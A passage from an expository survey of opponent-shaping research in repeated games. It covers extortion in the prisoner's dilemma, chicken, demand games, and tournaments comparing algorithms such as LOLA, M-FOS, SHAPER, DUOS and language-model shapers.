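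Two of these extortionate agents then trained against each other. If both had kept fixed extortion strategies, they would have ended in mutual defection, because two agents can't each gain several times as much as the other unless both gain nothing. But each agent also rewarded the other for cooperating, and both were still learning. With the paper's method, the agents became more cooperative within each episode, and training reinforced this until, on average across ten runs, they mostly cooperated. With A2C, pairs also moved toward cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

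Agents trained from scratch also learned to cooperate, as long as half their episodes were against random fixed strategies. They ended in mutual defection if the researchers removed these opponents or told the agents which opponent they were facing. Both changes gave the agents less need to adapt to their partners during an episode, so their partners had less opportunity to influence them. The adaptability that leaves an agent open to extortion therefore also seems to help two learning agents escape mutual defection.

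### Learners that refuse

Extortion works on learners that care only about their own payoff and treat the shaper's strategy as fixed. Press and Dyson point out that a learner that expects the shaper to respond can treat extortion as an ultimatum and refuse to cooperate, lowering both payoffs in the hope of a better split. If the shaper has permanently fixed its strategy, refusing only lowers the learner's payoff. People often refuse anyway, but more than half of the extortionate programs in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

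Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies that make extortion unprofitable. They call a strategy unbending if extortioners with higher extortion factors earn less against it. One example always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and cooperates 30 percent of the time after cooperating alone, 80 percent after defecting alone and 20 percent after mutual defection. With this strategy, the learner's average payoff falls short of 3 by exactly twice as much as the extortioner's. The next table again uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and gives the extortioner's average first.

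| Extortion factor | Learner gives in | Learner is unbending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

Against an unbending learner, an extortioner that wants to maximise its own payoff should lower its extortion factor to 1, which gives both players 3 per round. Until it does, the learner's refusal to give in lowers both payoffs. At a factor of 3, the learner loses 0.51 per round and the extortioner loses 1.53. If the extortioner then lowers its factor to 1, the learner gets 1.09 more per round than it would by giving in. The learner gains overall if the fair play lasts at least about half as long as the refusal did.

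A learner that refuses in this way takes over the shaper's role, because it now holds its strategy fixed while the other player adjusts. Chen and Fu modelled the cases between these extremes by letting both players adapt at different speeds. They found that even a fast-adapting player could bring about fair cooperation, as long as it stayed at least partly unbending. When the partner can change its whole strategy, some unbending strategies lead it to cooperate from any starting point. Others succeed only from some starting points, and from the rest the partner learns always to defect.

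Extortion can also backfire because of the payoffs. Chen and Fu give an example with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When only one player cooperates, the two payoffs total −1, which is worse than the total of 0 from mutual defection. Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, a player that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one averages −0.17. The extortioner averages −0.52, about three times the loss, because the extortion relation applies to losses as well as gains.

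McAvoy and colleagues studied a learner whose updates depend on more than its own payoff. When the two players' payoffs are close, it mostly accepts changes to its strategy that raise the total. When the payoffs are far apart, it mostly accepts changes that narrow the gap. In the simulations where only about 6 percent of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, most pairs reached it if one learner followed this rule.

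The rule works even if both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are then equal, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally, at its own expense. Once its cooperation depends strongly enough on what its selfish partner does, the partner gains by cooperating too. Both players end up better off than under mutual defection, so the gain is created rather than transferred. The fairness-minded learner shapes its partner without predicting how the partner learns.

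The same rule also leads to cooperation that requires taking turns. In a version where a lone defector gets 9, a lone cooperator gets −1, and two cooperators get 3 each, the players do best together by taking turns defecting, which averages 4 each. Two selfish learners usually failed to cooperate at all, but the great majority of pairs with one fairness-minded learner learned to alternate.

Against a fixed extortioner, this concern for fairness could lower the learner's payoff. The two payoffs are equal only at mutual defection, so narrowing the gap would pull the learner back toward 1 point per round. McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish learning had the advantage when learning rules evolved about as fast as strategies. But fairness-minded learners regularly displaced selfish ones when the rules evolved more slowly, because players then kept a rule long enough to benefit from the cooperation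 it produced.

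## Chicken, where one player must yield or both crash

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a player who always defects is to defect too. In chicken, the best response to a player who always goes straight is to swerve, so a shaper can profit just by refusing to yield. This section mostly uses these payoffs, with the shaper's first:

| | Learner swerves | Learner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
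| Shaper swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Shaper goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each goes straight half the time, and both average 2 because they crash in one round out of four. The total payoff is largest when both swerve, but that isn't an equilibrium, since either player could then get 4 by going straight.

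If the shaper commits to going straight, the learner swerves, because it gets 1 from swerving and 0 from crashing. The shaper then gets 4 and the learner gets 1, which can be compared with three baselines.

| Baseline | Shaper's gain | Learner's loss | Transferred | Created | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss over who yields (2.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
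| Both swerve (3, 3) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The commitment creates surplus only in the first row, where it ends the crashes. For two naive learners, the coin toss is usually the most realistic baseline. They don't stay at the mixed equilibrium, because a player that goes straight slightly more than half the time pushes the other toward swerving, which makes going straight even more rewarding. If both adjust their probabilities at the same rate, the one that starts more likely to go straight wins.

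### Half a commitment is enough

The shaper can get the learner to swerve without going straight every time. If the shaper goes straight with probability $p$, the learner averages $3 - 2p$ by swerving and $4 - 4p$ by going straight, so swerving is a best response once $p$ reaches one half. If the learner swerves at $p = 1/2$, the shaper averages 3.5 and the learner 2. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the shaper gains 1.5 and the learner loses nothing, so the whole gain is created surplus.

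When $p$ is above one half, the learner already swerves, and raising $p$ further lowers the learner's payoff by twice as much as it raises the shaper's. Going from half to full commitment raises the shaper's payoff by 0.5 and lowers the learner's by 1. A shaper that cares only about its own payoff will still commit fully.

Lee and colleagues ran repeated chicken with exactly these payoffs. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged 3.91 and the learner averaged 0.98, almost the same as under full commitment. The update rule they discovered, trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, averaged 3.51 and the learner averaged 1.74. These averages are close to the result of half a commitment, but they include rounds in which the learner was still adapting, so the rule may have produced them in another way. M-FOS earned 0.40 more than the discovered rule, and the learner facing it earned 0.76 less.

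### Two players that both expect the other to yield

LOLA's first-order formula explains both why it wins against a naive learner and why it does so badly against a copy of itself. If $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities that the LOLA player and its opponent go straight, the LOLA player's gradient is

$$1 - 2y + \eta\,(2 + 8x).$$

The first part, $1 - 2y$, is the naive gradient, which turns negative when the opponent goes straight more than half the time. The rest comes from predicting and steering the opponent's next step. If $\eta$ is above one half, the whole expression is positive whatever the players do. Against a naive learner, the LOLA player then always ends up going straight, and the naive learner always yields. But two LOLA players with the same $\eta$ both end up going straight, and each gets 0. Even with $\eta$ just above 0.1, two LOLA players that are already crashing will keep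 crashing, because each calculates that the other is about to swerve.

Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in a harsher version of Chicken, where each player loses 100 in a crash, a lone swerver loses 1 to the other player, and both get zero if both swerve. Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged 0.94 and the learner −0.97. Against itself, LOLA averaged −85.96, so it crashed in about 86 percent of rounds. Shapers trained over longer horizons can do just as badly together. When Lee and colleagues paired M-FOS with SHAPER, the two crashed almost constantly.

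Timing also affects which learner yields. M-FOS normally started from a random strategy, and LOLA began going straight after one update, so M-FOS yielded and averaged −0.94, while LOLA averaged 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its opening strategy, M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". As *COLA* (2022) explains it, each LOLA player assumes that it can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to being shaped itself. Letcher and colleagues' tandem game has the same problem in a milder form, since the riders can push a little too hard instead of crashing outright. If $s$ is the riders' combined effort, each LOLA rider's gradient is

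$$2(1-s) \;-\; 4\eta(1-s) \;+\; 4\eta s.$$

At the naive riders' resting point, $s = 1$, only the third term, the shaping term, is nonzero. It moves the LOLA riders' resting point to $s = (1-2\eta)/(1-4\eta)$, which is 4/3 when $\eta$ is 0.1. (The earlier figure of 1.31 comes from Hutter's version, which doesn't use the first-order approximation.) At 4/3, the riders lose an average of 4/9 each, and Letcher and colleagues measured the same loss over 300 runs. Riders using SOS averaged zero. As $\eta$ approaches one quarter, the LOLA riders' combined effort grows without limit.

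### Hutter's experiments

Hutter compared chicken with the prisoner's dilemma using payoffs that differ only when both players defect. In chicken, swerving counts as cooperating and going straight as defecting. In both games, each player gets 30 if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 40. If both defect, each gets 10 in the prisoner's dilemma and −30 in chicken.

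The players were transparent to each other, so each could predict how the other would act against it and respond to that prediction. To keep them from predicting each other forever, each had to ignore its prediction at least 0.1% of the time. Each player learned how often to rely on its prediction and with what probability to cooperate in each case. Players updated after each of 1,000 rounds, and Hutter repeated each pairing 100 times. Both players actually used a step size of 1, but the step size $\eta$ that they attributed to each other varied. The table gives LOLA players' average payoffs in the final round.

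| Players | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 20 each, on average | 10 each |
| $\eta = 1$ against $\eta = 1$ | 22.50 each | 28.80 each |
| $\eta = 3$ against $\eta = 1$ | 33.00, 9.80 | 29.37, 29.55 |
| $\eta = 3$ against $\eta = 3$ | 21.17 each | 29.79 each |
| $\eta = 3$ against $\eta = 10$ | 39.39, 1.00 | 29.08, 28.70 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA nearly tripled both players' payoffs, and the player that assumed a larger step size had no real advantage. In chicken, the player with $\eta = 3$ made its opponent yield most of the time. Against an opponent with $\eta = 1$, it gained 13.0 over the naive baseline, of which 10.2 was transferred and 2.8 created. SOS players showed the same pattern more clearly. The one with $\eta = 3$ moved toward going straight regardless of its prediction, which Hutter compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the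 window. It got close to 40 while its opponent got nothing.

A larger $\eta$ isn't always better, since the player with $\eta = 3$ also beat those with 10 and 30. Hutter suggests that a player that looks too far ahead relies too much on its opponent continuing in its current direction.

Hutter also treats the choice of $\eta$ as a game between the players' owners. In both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, $\eta = 3$ is the best choice or close to it against every alternative tested. If both owners choose it in the prisoner's dilemma, their players get almost everything cooperation offers. In chicken, their players get 21.17 each, barely more than two naive learners, but an owner who switches to $\eta = 1$ gets only 9.80. So the owners face the same conflict as their players over who yields.

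These results use the exact versions of LOLA and SOS, which compute the payoffs after the opponent's predicted step. When Hutter switched to the original first-order approximations and made $\eta$ large, both players went straight and crashed, and each lost 50 points compared with the naive average. SOS didn't prevent this, although Letcher and colleagues had designed it to avoid arrogance. SOS checks its direction against LookAhead, which also predicts that a crashing opponent will start swerving, so going straight can pass the check.

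LOLA also sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Hutter started both players close to a strategy that copies the other's predicted action. Two naive learners cooperated for a few hundred rounds, then their strategies began to diverge. Against an opponent that copies but makes occasional mistakes, a player does slightly better by always cooperating, since this avoids retaliation. But as the player stops retaliating, its opponent has less reason to cooperate. LOLA's shaping term counteracts this divergence because it accounts for how the opponent will respond.

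### Building a reputation for never yielding

A player can sometimes win at chicken without a visible commitment if its opponent suspects that it will never yield. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, worked out when this succeeds. Schmidt defines a game as having conflicting interests if the strategy a player would most like to commit to also limits the other player to its security level, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself. Chicken fits this definition because a learner facing a shaper that always goes straight gets at most 1, which it can guarantee itself by swerving.

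Suppose the learner believes there is some chance, however small, that the shaper is a type that always goes straight. Schmidt proved that a shaper that is patient enough compared with the learner then averages nearly 4 or more in every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever other types the learner considers possible.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine solved the simplest case in 1989, in which the learner cares only about the current round. This learner goes straight only if it thinks the shaper is at most 50 percent likely to do the same. Each crash therefore at least doubles the learner's estimate of the chance that it faces the unyielding type. If that estimate starts at 1 percent, six crashes raise it to at least 64 percent and the learner swerves from then on, so there can be at most six crashes.

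Each player loses 15 points over six crashes, compared with tossing a coin to decide who yields. The shaper then gains 1.5 points per round and breaks even after 16 rounds in total, when the learner is 30 points behind. Because these gains come entirely from the learner, the two players never recover their combined loss from the crashes.

A learner that cares about the future may hold out longer, hoping that the shaper will give in, but Schmidt showed that it can't do so indefinitely. It keeps accepting crashes only if it expects the shaper to yield soon with at least some minimum probability, and each time the shaper doesn't yield, the learner suspects more strongly that it never will. A more patient learner can hold out longer, so the shaper has to be even more patient.

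The result depends on the learner having nothing to lose by yielding. In most games without conflicting interests, a learner might not play its best response, in case some types of shaper would punish it for doing so. In chicken, the learner doesn't face this risk because the unyielding shaper already holds it to its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself.

If each player suspects that the other might never yield, they can't both average 4. The advantage goes to the player that is sufficiently more patient, or sufficiently more likely to be the unyielding type. Two equally patient copies of the same algorithm don't differ in these ways, so neither has this advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem holds but guarantees only a payoff of 1, because the best single action to commit to is defection.

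Schmidt's players reason about each other's types, which gradient learners don't do. But a learner that yields after enough crashes gives the shaper the same incentive to outlast it.

### When each player insists on its own fair outcome

Two players may also clash when neither is trying to exploit the other. In the chicken game above, mutual swerving gives both players equal payoffs and the largest total, so they can easily agree that it is fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied games without such an obvious choice, including a lopsided battle of the sexes.

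| | Second player picks B | Second player picks S |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player picks S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

B gives the larger total and S gives equal payoffs, so either is defensible. If the first player insists on B and the second on S, both players get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and paired them. One of their algorithms, a variant of tit-for-tat, learns to cooperate toward a chosen standard of fairness and punishes partners that deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the paired agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did much worse if they had learned different standards. LOLA agents weren't given a standard, but separate training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate.

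The researchers also built an asymmetric version of the Coin Game and scored pairs from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best result under one of the standards. When the first player aimed for the largest total and the second for equality, the pair scored 0.12. With the standards swapped, the pair scored 0.92, so disagreement greatly lowered the score in only one of the two arrangements. In this game, the agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for defection and punished it.

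Stastny and colleagues address this by letting agents accept more than one standard. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following another standard it accepts and, if so, picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards on that list. In the pairing that scored 0.12, letting the second player accept several standards raised the score to 0.69, and letting the first player do so instead raised it to 0.91.

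A flexible agent is at a disadvantage against a partner that accepts only one standard, because the partner always gets its way. Choosing whether to be flexible or rigid therefore resembles chicken. A rigid agent does best against a flexible one, but two rigid agents with different standards can both end up with nothing.

### Turn-taking and shared signals

Players can avoid crashes by taking turns going straight, or by flipping a coin that both can see to decide who does. Either way, each player averages 2.5. Neither gains by disobeying in a single round, since a player told to swerve knows that the other will go straight. Stastny and colleagues recommend a shared coin for symmetric games with conflicting preferences, where any impartial standard would favour it.

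A private signal does slightly better in chicken. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and tells each player only its own action. A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. It averages 2 whether it obeys or disobeys, so it has no reason to disobey. Each player then averages (3 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 2.67.

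Mutual swerving is better still, and patient players can sustain it without a signal. Suppose they agree that if one of them goes straight, the other will go straight in every later round. A cheater then gets 4 once and 1 in each later round. Players gain nothing by cheating if they value each round at a third or more of the one before, and the threat is credible because the punisher gets 4 per round. In a repeated version of chicken, Hutter found more mutual swerving than in the one-shot version with predictions, over a wide range of $\eta$.

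Training can also favour mutual swerving. The rule Lee and colleagues discovered averaged 2.92 against itself in chicken, even though they had trained it only on the prisoner's dilemma. A variant trained on chicken entirely in self-play reached full mutual swerving within 12 matches. Because the copies shared credit during training, neither could improve its score by making the other yield.

All of these arrangements are vulnerable to a shaper facing a learner. Against a partner that follows the coin, a shaper that always goes straight averages 2, half a point less than if it followed the coin too. But the partner averages only 0.5, and it could get 1 by always swerving. If it learns to do that, the shaper gets 4 per round. The coin remains useful only if the partner keeps going straight on its turns, losing half a point per round, until the shaper gives up.

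## The same shaping algorithms compared across four games

Two studies ran the same shaping algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, chicken and the stag hunt. Holding the algorithm fixed makes it easier to see how much the outcome depends on the game.

### Language models as shapers and learners

Garcia Segura and colleagues call their algorithm ShapeLLM. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. A naive learner's prompt contains the payoffs and the outcome of the last round, and the learner replies with a single letter for its action. After each episode of 20 rounds, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO adjusts a small set of added parameters to raise the learner's payoff.

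The shaper's prompt also contains its running tally of past outcomes across a trial of five episodes. As with SHAPER, the shaper's parameters change only at the end of the trial.

Each trained pair then played 100 games of 20 rounds. The averages below come from five training runs, or ten for the baselines in chicken and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0.

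| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, learner | Transferred | Created | Change in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.06 | +2.06 |
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 0 | 2.66 | +5.32 |

The baseline for matching pennies is rounded from −0.03 and 0.03.

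In every game, the shaper came close to the highest payoff in its matrix, and the learner got roughly what that outcome gives the other player. The learner's payoff for that outcome is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, −1 in matching pennies, 1 in chicken and 4 in the stag hunt. How much shaping changes the total payoff depends on where two naive learners would have ended up. The total could rise a lot in the stag hunt, where nine of ten baseline runs settled on hare, but hardly at all in chicken, where the naive learners had already stopped crashing.

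The prisoner's dilemma result required a learner that kept mistakenly cooperating while the shaper defected. The payoffs imply that this happened in about 97 percent of rounds. If the learner had received at least its security level of 1, the shaper could have averaged at most 3.67.

During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. Test games of 50 and 100 rounds gave almost the same payoffs, but the learner was no longer updating during them, so these games don't show whether it would eventually have escaped.

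The result also depended somewhat on the prompt. With the payoffs presented as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and the learner 0.53, so the transferred part fell from 0.90 to 0.47. With the order of the actions reversed, both models began by cooperating almost every time, and shaping worked only with an added reward for varying the actions early in training.

In chicken, the letters that stood for the actions could decide which player yielded. To test whether the shaper's advantage came only from having more information, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of past outcomes within the episode. This player averaged 2.60 and the other 1.38. But when they changed the other player's letters to N and M, which made it more aggressive at the start, the better-informed player yielded in every run and got 1.00, while the other got 3.00. When a shaper faced a learner with these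 same letters, the shaper got 2.99 and the learner 1.01. Compared with this baseline, shaping reversed who yielded and moved 1.99 from the learner to the shaper, leaving the total unchanged.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also trained a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma that received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, while the learner's payoffs stayed the same. The two cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds. The shaper averaged 5.88 with the bonus, or about 3.03 by the original payoffs, and the learner averaged 2.86. By the original payoffs, both players gained about two points over mutual defection, so all of the shaper's gain was created rather than transferred from the learner. This shaper averaged about 0.93 less than the selfish shaper, and its learner averaged 2.76 more than the selfish shaper's learner.

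With the bonus, the shaper still has a reason to punish a defector, because defecting remains its better reply. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. Against a defector, it would then earn 4 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so the learner could defect without being punished.

### A tournament of shaping algorithms

Lee and colleagues compared DUOS, the update rule they had discovered, with established algorithms. After each match of 20 rounds, DUOS adjusts its probability of each action in five situations: the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A small network calculates the adjustments for each situation from how often it arose, what the opponent did in it and how much DUOS earned.

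The researchers trained the rule over many runs of 100 matches, adding random changes to its updates and reinforcing those that led to higher payoffs later in the run. The training opponents were 40 percent copies of DUOS, 40 percent naive learners and 20 percent fixed strategies. Six more rounds of training added opponents that had learned to exploit the current version of the rule. With this extra stage, DUOS beat all six opponents in matching pennies, up from three.

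In the tournament, each pair played 50 matches, and the researchers repeated this 128 times for each pair of trained copies. An entrant's score was its average payoff per round against the others. The entrants didn't all have the same information.

| Entrant | Games | Information used during play |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | All four | Moves and own payoffs in the last match, own payoff matrix |
| SHAPER | All four | Its own record of every round |
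| M-FOS | All four | The opponent's strategy after each match |
| Naive learner | All four | The opponent's strategy after each match |
| LOLA and POLA versions | All four | Moves in the last match, both payoff matrices |
| Reciprocator | All but matching pennies | The opponent's strategy and payoffs, 2,048 practice matches per update |
| M-FOS-H | Prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies | Moves in the last match |
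| COALA-PG | Prisoner's dilemma | Its own record of every round |

POLA is a variant of LOLA that penalises large changes in its own behaviour. Reciprocator adds a reward for returning the favours and harms it receives. M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that observes moves instead of strategies. COALA-PG trains agents to take other players' learning into account.

Lee and colleagues first tried to reproduce each algorithm's published results. SHAPER scored 2.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, slightly below the required 3.15, so they included it with a warning. Reciprocator passed with its released code but not with its published formula. Their own reconstruction of COALA-PG passed only one of its two checks. They excluded LOQA, which failed in five of six runs, and Advantage Alignment, which failed in all six. M-FOS passed its checks in the three games where they had something to compare it with,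 so its results are among the more reliable.

### M-FOS against a learner and against another shaper

The table gives M-FOS's payoff first in each pairing. The researchers trained M-FOS and SHAPER separately for each game.

| Game | Two naive learners | M-FOS, naive learner | M-FOS, SHAPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | About 1.1 each | 3.88, 1.08 | 1.42, 1.35 |
| Matching pennies | 0 each | 0.47, −0.47 | −0.35, 0.35 |
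| Chicken | About 2.5 each | 3.91, 0.98 | 0.06, 0.26 |
| Stag hunt | 2.5 to 3.8 each | 3.93, 3.94 | 3.97, 3.97 |

Three of the baselines are estimates, because Lee and colleagues published most self-play scores only on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant in the game to 1 for the best. In chicken, DUOS had the best raw score, 2.92, and the naive learner had a scaled score of 0.848. Since raw scores can't be below 0, the naive learner averaged at least 2.48, close to the 2.5 that two naive learners get if one yields throughout. The stag hunt estimate is much less precise, but it is enough to show that both players gained.

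Against the naive learner, M-FOS earned nearly the same in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gained about 2.8, almost all of which was new surplus. In chicken, it gained about 1.4 and the learner lost about 1.5, so the whole gain came from the learner and total payoff fell slightly. In the stag hunt, the learner gained as much as M-FOS. The two studies' results for the learner clearly differ only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it lost 0.90 against ShapeLLM and almost nothing against M-FOS.

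Differences in the learners and the scoring may explain this. The tournament's learner computes its gradient exactly and takes large steps, so it can respond quickly when cooperation stops benefiting it. Garcia Segura and colleagues' language model learned from sampled games. Garcia Segura and colleagues' scores also leave out the training period, when the shaper was still encouraging the learner to cooperate, while the tournament counts all 50 matches.

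A fast learner can still be exploited. In matching pennies, M-FOS took 0.47 per round from the tournament's naive learner, compared with 0.20 in Lu and colleagues' original experiment. The tournament's learner took steps ten times as large, so a shaper that stays one step ahead has more to exploit.

M-FOS's access to the learner's strategy also affected how payoffs were divided. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS-H averaged 3.13 against the naive learner, which got 1.83. The total was 4.96, the same as with M-FOS, but the learner got 0.75 more. The two versions also differ in design, so access to the learner's strategy may not be the only cause.

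DUOS did even better against the same learner without seeing its strategy, averaging 3.96 to the learner's 0.90. To find out how, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the start. DUOS then averaged only 1.42 and the learner 1.15. The learner cooperated in 14 percent of rounds in the last match, compared with 93 percent in the original matches' last match. DUOS's final strategy exploits a cooperative learner, but DUOS needed a series of changing strategies to make the learner cooperate.

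### Why the rankings reverse

The next table gives the places of five entrants in each game.

| Entrant | Prisoner's dilemma (of 9) | Matching pennies (of 7) | Chicken (of 7) | Stag hunt (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| SHAPER | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| M-FOS | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Naive learner | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Reciprocator | 7 | – | 1 | 7 |

M-FOS came first in the stag hunt and last in chicken, although it earned almost the same against the naive learner in both games. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, and both had learned to hunt stag in the stag hunt and go straight in chicken. Both strategies work well against a learner that adapts. When M-FOS and SHAPER played each other, hunting stag still earned both almost the maximum, but in chicken they both went straight and crashed in about 94 percent of rounds. Each earned over two points less there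 than a naive learner gets against a copy of itself. Hutter's LOLA players crashed for a similar reason.

Entrants that yielded did better against M-FOS and SHAPER. The naive learner scored 0.98 against each and Reciprocator 0.82, while the LOLA version and DUOS scored about 0.1 or less. This was enough to put Reciprocator and the naive learner in the top two places, even though M-FOS and SHAPER got most of their points from opponents that yielded.

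The ranking therefore depends on which other algorithms take part. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to chicken after computing the first results. DUOS then dropped from first place to third, and the naive learner rose from fourth to second, even though its score fell from 1.64 to 1.53. On the 0-to-1 scale the researchers used to average results across games, the naive learner's chicken score rose from 0.20 to 0.87. DUOS still had the highest overall average, but scores on this scale depend on the best and worst results in the field as well as on an algorithm's own payoff.

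An entrant can score higher and still place lower. DUOS played chicken and the stag hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers trained a rule on chicken instead, DUOS's score rose from 1.81 to 2.11 in the field without SHAPER, but DUOS fell from first place to third. The new rule yielded to M-FOS, which raised DUOS's score against M-FOS from 0.11 to 0.98 and M-FOS's average score from 1.60 to 2.31. In this field, the new rule is better for an owner who wants the most points, but it rewards opponents for refusing to yield.

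Winning a pairing, meaning earning more than the opponent, is a poor guide to an entrant's total earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, but never by more than 0.27 per round. It had the highest average, 2.18, largely because of its earnings from the naive learner. Without that pairing, its average would still have been the highest, at 1.93 compared with 1.83 for the LOLA version.

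In the stag hunt, DUOS earned more than its partner in all six pairings but came fifth. A player can earn more than its partner only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which gives the player 3 instead of the 4 it would get if both hunted stag. DUOS earned 3.36 against the naive learner's 2.49. M-FOS earned slightly less than the naive learner when the two were paired, but both earned more than 3.9.

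Winning and scoring are more closely linked in matching pennies, because a player's margin is always twice its payoff. DUOS still came second to SHAPER despite winning every pairing, because SHAPER won by more on average. SHAPER took only 0.13 per round from the naive learner, while M-FOS took 0.47. SHAPER had trained against a learner that estimated its gradient from sampled play, so its methods may not have suited a learner that computes the gradient exactly.

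### Larger games and language

Khan and colleagues also tested the prisoner's dilemma on the token-collecting grid they used for matching pennies, where cooperating takes a series of moves rather than the single move it takes in a two-by-two game. Two naive learners trained together got 5.56 each per episode. SHAPER got 22.44 and its learner 21.49, so both got about four times as much as the naive learners, and none of SHAPER's gain came from its learner. One version of M-FOS got 15.49 and its learner 23.88, so the learner benefited more than the shaper.

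The Coin Game, another grid version of the dilemma, gave a very different result in the same study. SHAPER got 4.63 and its learner got −3.35, compared with 0.47 and 0.26 for two naive learners. SHAPER therefore gained 4.16, of which 3.61 was transferred from the learner and 0.55 was created. Khan and colleagues argue that the Coin Game has flaws that let very simple strategies succeed at shaping. Still, the contrast means that knowing a game is a prisoner's dilemma isn't enough to tell whether a shaper will help or harm the learner.

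DUOS didn't learn to shape in the Coin Game. The game has too many positions for DUOS to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues limited its rule to scaling an ordinary learner's updates up or down, and DUOS learned to leave them almost unchanged.

Language gives players more ways to influence each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues' models could only name an action, but Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to divide items and, in one game, to negotiate first. In the simpler version, each player asks for some of every item, and if they ask for more than there is, the supply is split in proportion to their requests. Suppose one player values a hat at 10 and a book at 1, and the other values them the other way round. If both ask for everything, each gets half, worth 5.5 per hat and book, whereas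 each would get 10 if both asked only for what they value more. But either player could get more in that round by asking for everything, so the game closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

In the negotiation game, the players divide coins. Each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much it values the coins. Each then sends a message before requesting a share. Without communication, the players can't tell who values the coins more.

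Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models behave greedily in both of these games and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained this way also exploited GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was too cooperative when set to reason only briefly. These results support using a poor outcome as the baseline for two naive learners, even when the models start out inclined to cooperate.

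They then trained models with Advantage Alignment, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues had excluded. It adds a term to the ordinary update that favours actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that harm the other player when the agent has done worse. This builds in a form of reciprocity, while ShapeLLM has to learn any such strategy from its own rewards.

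The resulting agents earned higher joint payoffs and resisted greedy partners. When Piche and colleagues froze one of them and trained a naive learner against it, the learner moved toward cooperation instead of exploiting it. Some of these researchers had helped develop Advantage Alignment, and Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce its earlier results with small networks, so an independent test would be especially useful. The method also uses both players' rewards during training, but a shaper facing a stranger would not have access to the stranger's rewards.

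## Ultimatum and demand games, where a responder is trained to take less

The language models that Piche and colleagues trained valued the items differently, so a better division could raise the total. In the ultimatum game and the Nash demand game, players instead divide a fixed sum of money, and sharing it differently can't make it larger. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the Nash demand game, both players name the amount they want at the same time. Each gets its demand if the two demands add up to no more than the sum, and otherwise both get nothing.

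When both players accept a split, any increase in the shaper's share comes entirely from the learner. If the responder rejects the offer, or the players' demands add up to more than the sum available, both get nothing. Shaping can raise the total payoff only if the players would otherwise have sometimes failed to agree or left money unclaimed.

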